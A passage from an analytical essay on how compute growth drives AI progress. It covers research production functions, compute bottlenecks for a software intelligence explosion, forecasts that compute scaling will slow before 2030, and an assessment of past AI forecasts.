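The regression across released models gave a smaller estimate of about one month of ECI progress per doubling. The two estimates can't both be right if effective compute explains all ECI progress. At 1.3 points per doubling, a gain of 15.5 points a year would take 12 effective doublings, so better methods would have to match an almost 800-fold increase in compute every year, far more than any direct estimate. The regression probably understates the effect of compute, and RL and longer thinking may raise scores in ways that a single multiplier doesn't capture. One to four months is a reasonable range for the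 direct effect of a doubling.

### How developers divide their compute

So far the calculation includes only the compute in a final training run, which is a small part of what a developer uses. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports on documents the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, but had spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion. Training and research compute together bring spending on research and development to $5 billion.

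According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), only 9.6% of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share is uncertain, mostly because of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI allows for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The run would have cost about $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end of their ranges, and $1.2 billion if all were at the high end.

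Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The final runs' share of the computation performed is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments often leave chips idle between runs or after a failure.

If a developer with OpenAI's 2024 budget doubled its cluster and kept the same split, it would use about nine tenths of the new research capacity for work other than final runs. It could also double its final runs without any new chips by moving another tenth of the budget to them. Developers can therefore keep enlarging their biggest runs to some extent after their clusters stop growing, by cutting back on experiments.

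AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for AI progress through 2027, projects that this emphasis on research will continue. The leading company would devote 35% of its compute to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and 5–10% to running the AIs that do the research. Training runs and outside customers would each get about 20%.

### Research with twice the compute

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A common form is:

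progress ∝ (labor^a × compute^(1−a))^λ

Progress is the rate at which methods improve. Labor is the amount of research work done by people or AI systems, and compute is the computing power they have for experiments. The exponent a sets how much labor matters relative to compute. λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort among teams working in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling both inputs doubles progress, and at lower values it raises progress by less.

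With a = 0.5 and λ = 1, doubling the compute multiplies research speed by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Methods would then add 2.2 doublings a year instead of 1.6, and overall progress would be 17% faster. If λ is 0.7, research speed is multiplied by only 1.27.

But the extra speed fades as the easier discoveries run out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this effect:

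dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the available methods, E is the compute for experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a one-time doubling of E, methods improve faster for a while, then return to their earlier growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that such adjustments have a half-life of months, because compute is growing so fast. Efficiency stays permanently higher than it would have been without the doubling, by a factor of 2^(λ/β).

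They cite estimates for OpenAI of 0.95 for λ/β and about 0.67 for labor's share of research. If compute is the only input to research, doubling it eventually makes methods 1.9 times as efficient as they would have been. If labor has a two-thirds share, the factor is 1.24. With the doubled training run included, a doubled cluster yields 1.3 to 1.95 effective doublings, or four to six months of progress instead of three. In this model, the gain from research happens only once.

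### When compute is a bottleneck

Under the formula above, a developer can make up for any shortage of compute with enough labor. At the opposite extreme, progress is proportional to whichever input is scarcer. In that case, a second cluster would double the research speed of a developer short of compute, but hiring would not increase it. If the developer were short of researchers instead, the second cluster would not speed up its research.

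A more general formula covers the cases in between:

progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ (rho) is zero, this is the earlier formula with a = 0.5 and λ = 1. The more negative ρ is, the closer the formula comes to a strict bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the formula to calculate how fast research could become with unlimited AI labor and no new chips. The formula also gives the effect of doubling compute, both at the starting balance of labor and compute and after AI has multiplied labor by 1,000.

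| ρ | Maximum research speed with unlimited labor | Speed-up from doubling compute now | Speed-up from doubling compute with 1,000× the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.41× | 1.41× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 1.40× | 1.73× |
| −0.4 | about 6× | 1.38× | 1.91× |
| −1 | 2× | 1.33× | 2.00× |

At the starting balance, the value of a doubled cluster hardly depends on ρ, so a developer can learn little from present experience about which row is right. The rows diverge when AI does most of the research. If compute is a real bottleneck, research speed then depends almost entirely on the size of the cluster.

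*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily compute and staff can replace each other. It uses 27 observations of wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies respond to such a change by using a lot more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes.

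By that test they are, because the estimated elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), was 2.58, and any value above 1 means there is no hard bottleneck. The researchers then counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute. Those experiments became more expensive as the runs grew, and the estimated elasticity fell to about zero, which means a strict bottleneck.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, which fixes the number of large experiments. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. If that estimate is right, a doubled cluster speeds up research only when the developer keeps its training runs the same size. If the training runs also double in size, the developer can do no more near-full-size experiments than before.

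### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has made the most detailed case that compute won't hold research back early in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without new hardware. Skeptics usually borrow ρ from other industries, where estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson replies in the Forethought note that those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. He adds that the estimates reflect the effect of adding more workers rather than smarter ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best.

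His other main point is that more efficient methods let a company run more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near full size count, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. But training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments has fallen for a decade, yet methods kept improving. This is strong evidence against a strict bottleneck, though not against a milder one.

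Davidson thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives much more weight to shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. Data could run short even if compute doesn't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* divides the compute constraint into compute for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. A larger cluster can ease all three constraints, but not a shortage of data or human judgment.

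METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute led Davidson to revise his view in November 2026. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, and the second, where a compute bottleneck would appear, only slightly stronger. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. A twofold speed-up is also compatible with every row of the table above, including the one with a maximum of 2×.

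Even without an explosion, automating AI research would increase how much a new cluster speeds up research. The number of automated researchers a company can run is proportional to its compute, so doubling the cluster would double labor as well as experiments. In the formula with λ = 1, research would then go twice as fast instead of 1.4 times as fast. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson estimates that automating research would make methods improve 3.3 times as fast. If methods account for half of all progress, the total pace would be 2.1 times as fast. That estimate assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate.

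### Methods that need larger clusters

Predictions of an intelligence explosion often rest on a ratio, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, progress accelerates on its own once AI does the research. But some methods become more valuable as training runs grow, so past growth in efficiency may partly reflect growth in hardware, in which case estimates of r are too high.

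Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably compare new methods with old ones every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. An example with invented numbers shows how the error arises. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it uses new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and reaches a result that would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the old methods. The company reports a 3.3× gain. To remove the effect of the larger run, it should train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, the company overstated its progress by about a third.

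Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* presents evidence for a larger effect, based on the work of Gundlach and colleagues. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency appears to have risen 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it appears to have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain comes from the transformer. Gundlach's team may have understated the dependence on scale, because they gave mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, a fixed advantage of 2×. Other studies estimate an advantage of 7× at 10^22 FLOP or 20× at 10^20, rising with compute.

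The two arguments are compatible because they rest on different baselines. In an eight-year comparison, the transformer's lead keeps growing because the baseline remains an obsolete design, while a yearly comparison resets the baseline to the latest design. Davidson's correction is therefore right for a company that measures its progress often.

But it leaves out discovery. The *Notes* describe pools of methods that become available as compute grows, because even a clumsy version of a good method stands out in a large test. A company with a fixed cluster might therefore find fewer new methods. Testing the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale can't detect this, because researchers found those methods while their clusters were growing. Conversely, a much larger cluster might make so many methods available that research speeds up even if hardware then stays fixed.

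### Why compute growth may slow

Companies are unlikely to stop adding compute, but several forecasts expect slower growth before 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, bases its forecast on lead time, the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data center takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, so investors who want to see results before paying for the next step must wait longer each time. OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing 2.2× a year, and at that rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until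 around 2035.

No slowdown had appeared by late 2026. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing even faster. But a company's compute can't grow faster than the chip supply indefinitely. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If supply keeps growing at that rate, a developer that uses a tenth of all new chips and whose needs grow 4× a year would need the entire supply in less than five years. To avoid that, the industry would have to expand faster from a base of nearly $1 trillion a year in capital spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

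Longer training runs have also contributed to past growth in training compute, but they can't do so forever. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to 3.6×, and in the simplest model progress would slow by about 12%.

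Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, projected the largest training systems for each chip generation in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). His estimates of training compute assume 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization and runs of three and a half months.

| Year | Training system | Approximate cost | Training compute of one model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | not given | 2 × 10^25 |
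| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | next generation, if companies can pay for it | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

Between 2022 and 2026, the systems' speed grows 3.55× a year, mostly because companies spend more. Continuing that growth to 2030 would take a system costing $770 billion, which Nesov considered impossible without enormous commercial success. Once spending levels off, speed would grow only about 1.4× a year, as computing gets cheaper. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

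The 2026 row has held up well, since the finished Abilene campus has about 400,000 GPUs. The growth rate after 2028 is more doubtful. One reader replied that chip production and chip design should still improve enough for growth of 1.56× a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Nesov answered that even eliminating chipmakers' profit margins would save less than three years. Revenue has grown quickly since he wrote, so the $140 billion system looks easier to pay for.

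Chip supply allows more than this. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that chipmakers could supply enough accelerators for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the bottom of that range in late 2028 and the central figure in early 2030. Money and construction time are therefore likely to slow developers before chip supply does, and the sites now under construction suggest slower growth in 2027.

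### What slower growth would do to progress

The effect of slower compute growth on AI progress depends on whether methods keep improving without more hardware. Suppose compute growth falls from 3.55× to 1.4× a year. If methods still add 3× a year, progress continues at 61% of its old pace. If methods improve only as fast as experimental compute allows, progress falls to about 27% of its old pace.

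Whitfill and colleagues take the second view. In their model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, flattening somewhat at the top, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation across models and benchmarks. They estimated the slope at about 0.45, which means that doubling a model's compute lengthens its horizon by about 37%, a little more than in the regressions across released models.

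OpenAI's spending projections suggest that compute growth will slow around 2028. If it does, a model would reach a 50% chance of completing a month-long task in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown.

The forecast assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better methods. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Adding AI researchers, which the model excludes by design, could change it a lot. If AI assistance caused most of the speed-up in METR's results at Anthropic, as METR guesses, the delays in this forecast are too long.

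A slowdown would also take time to show, so progress in the first years could look stronger than it is. In the discussion of Nesov's essay, one reader estimated that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half, because researchers would find better ways to use what they already had.

### How past forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, were among those who underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Todd himself correctly predicted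 that pretraining, RL, longer thinking and agent software would all keep delivering gains, but his extrapolations of the trend were too low. He expected 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

AI 2027 erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised that estimate to about 75%. They also expect growth in training compute and human research staff to slow, which would slow progress until AI research labor compensates.

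AI 2027's hardware projections look more accurate so far than its overall pace. AI 2027 projected that a leading company would use more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024 for training runs, and more than 20 times as much for outside customers. OpenAI's compute budget rose about sevenfold in dollars between 2024 and 2026. If computing per dollar improves 1.4× a year, the 2026 budget buys about 14 times as much compute as the 2024 budget did, with a year still to go. Nobody outside the company can check how it divides that compute, so the projected split between training, experiments and customers remains untested.

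A forecast can also predict benchmark performance correctly but be wrong about performance on real work. In Naam's comparison, a conversion of ECI scores from September 2026 gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to the 33 and 41 reported earlier, so part of the larger gap comes from comparing different models.

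If the gap stays constant, it delays milestones without changing the pace. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. A widening gap would be more serious, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may have been impossible for any model. But if real work improves more slowly than benchmark scores, a doubling of compute that brings the scores forward by three months will improve useful work by less than the scores suggest.
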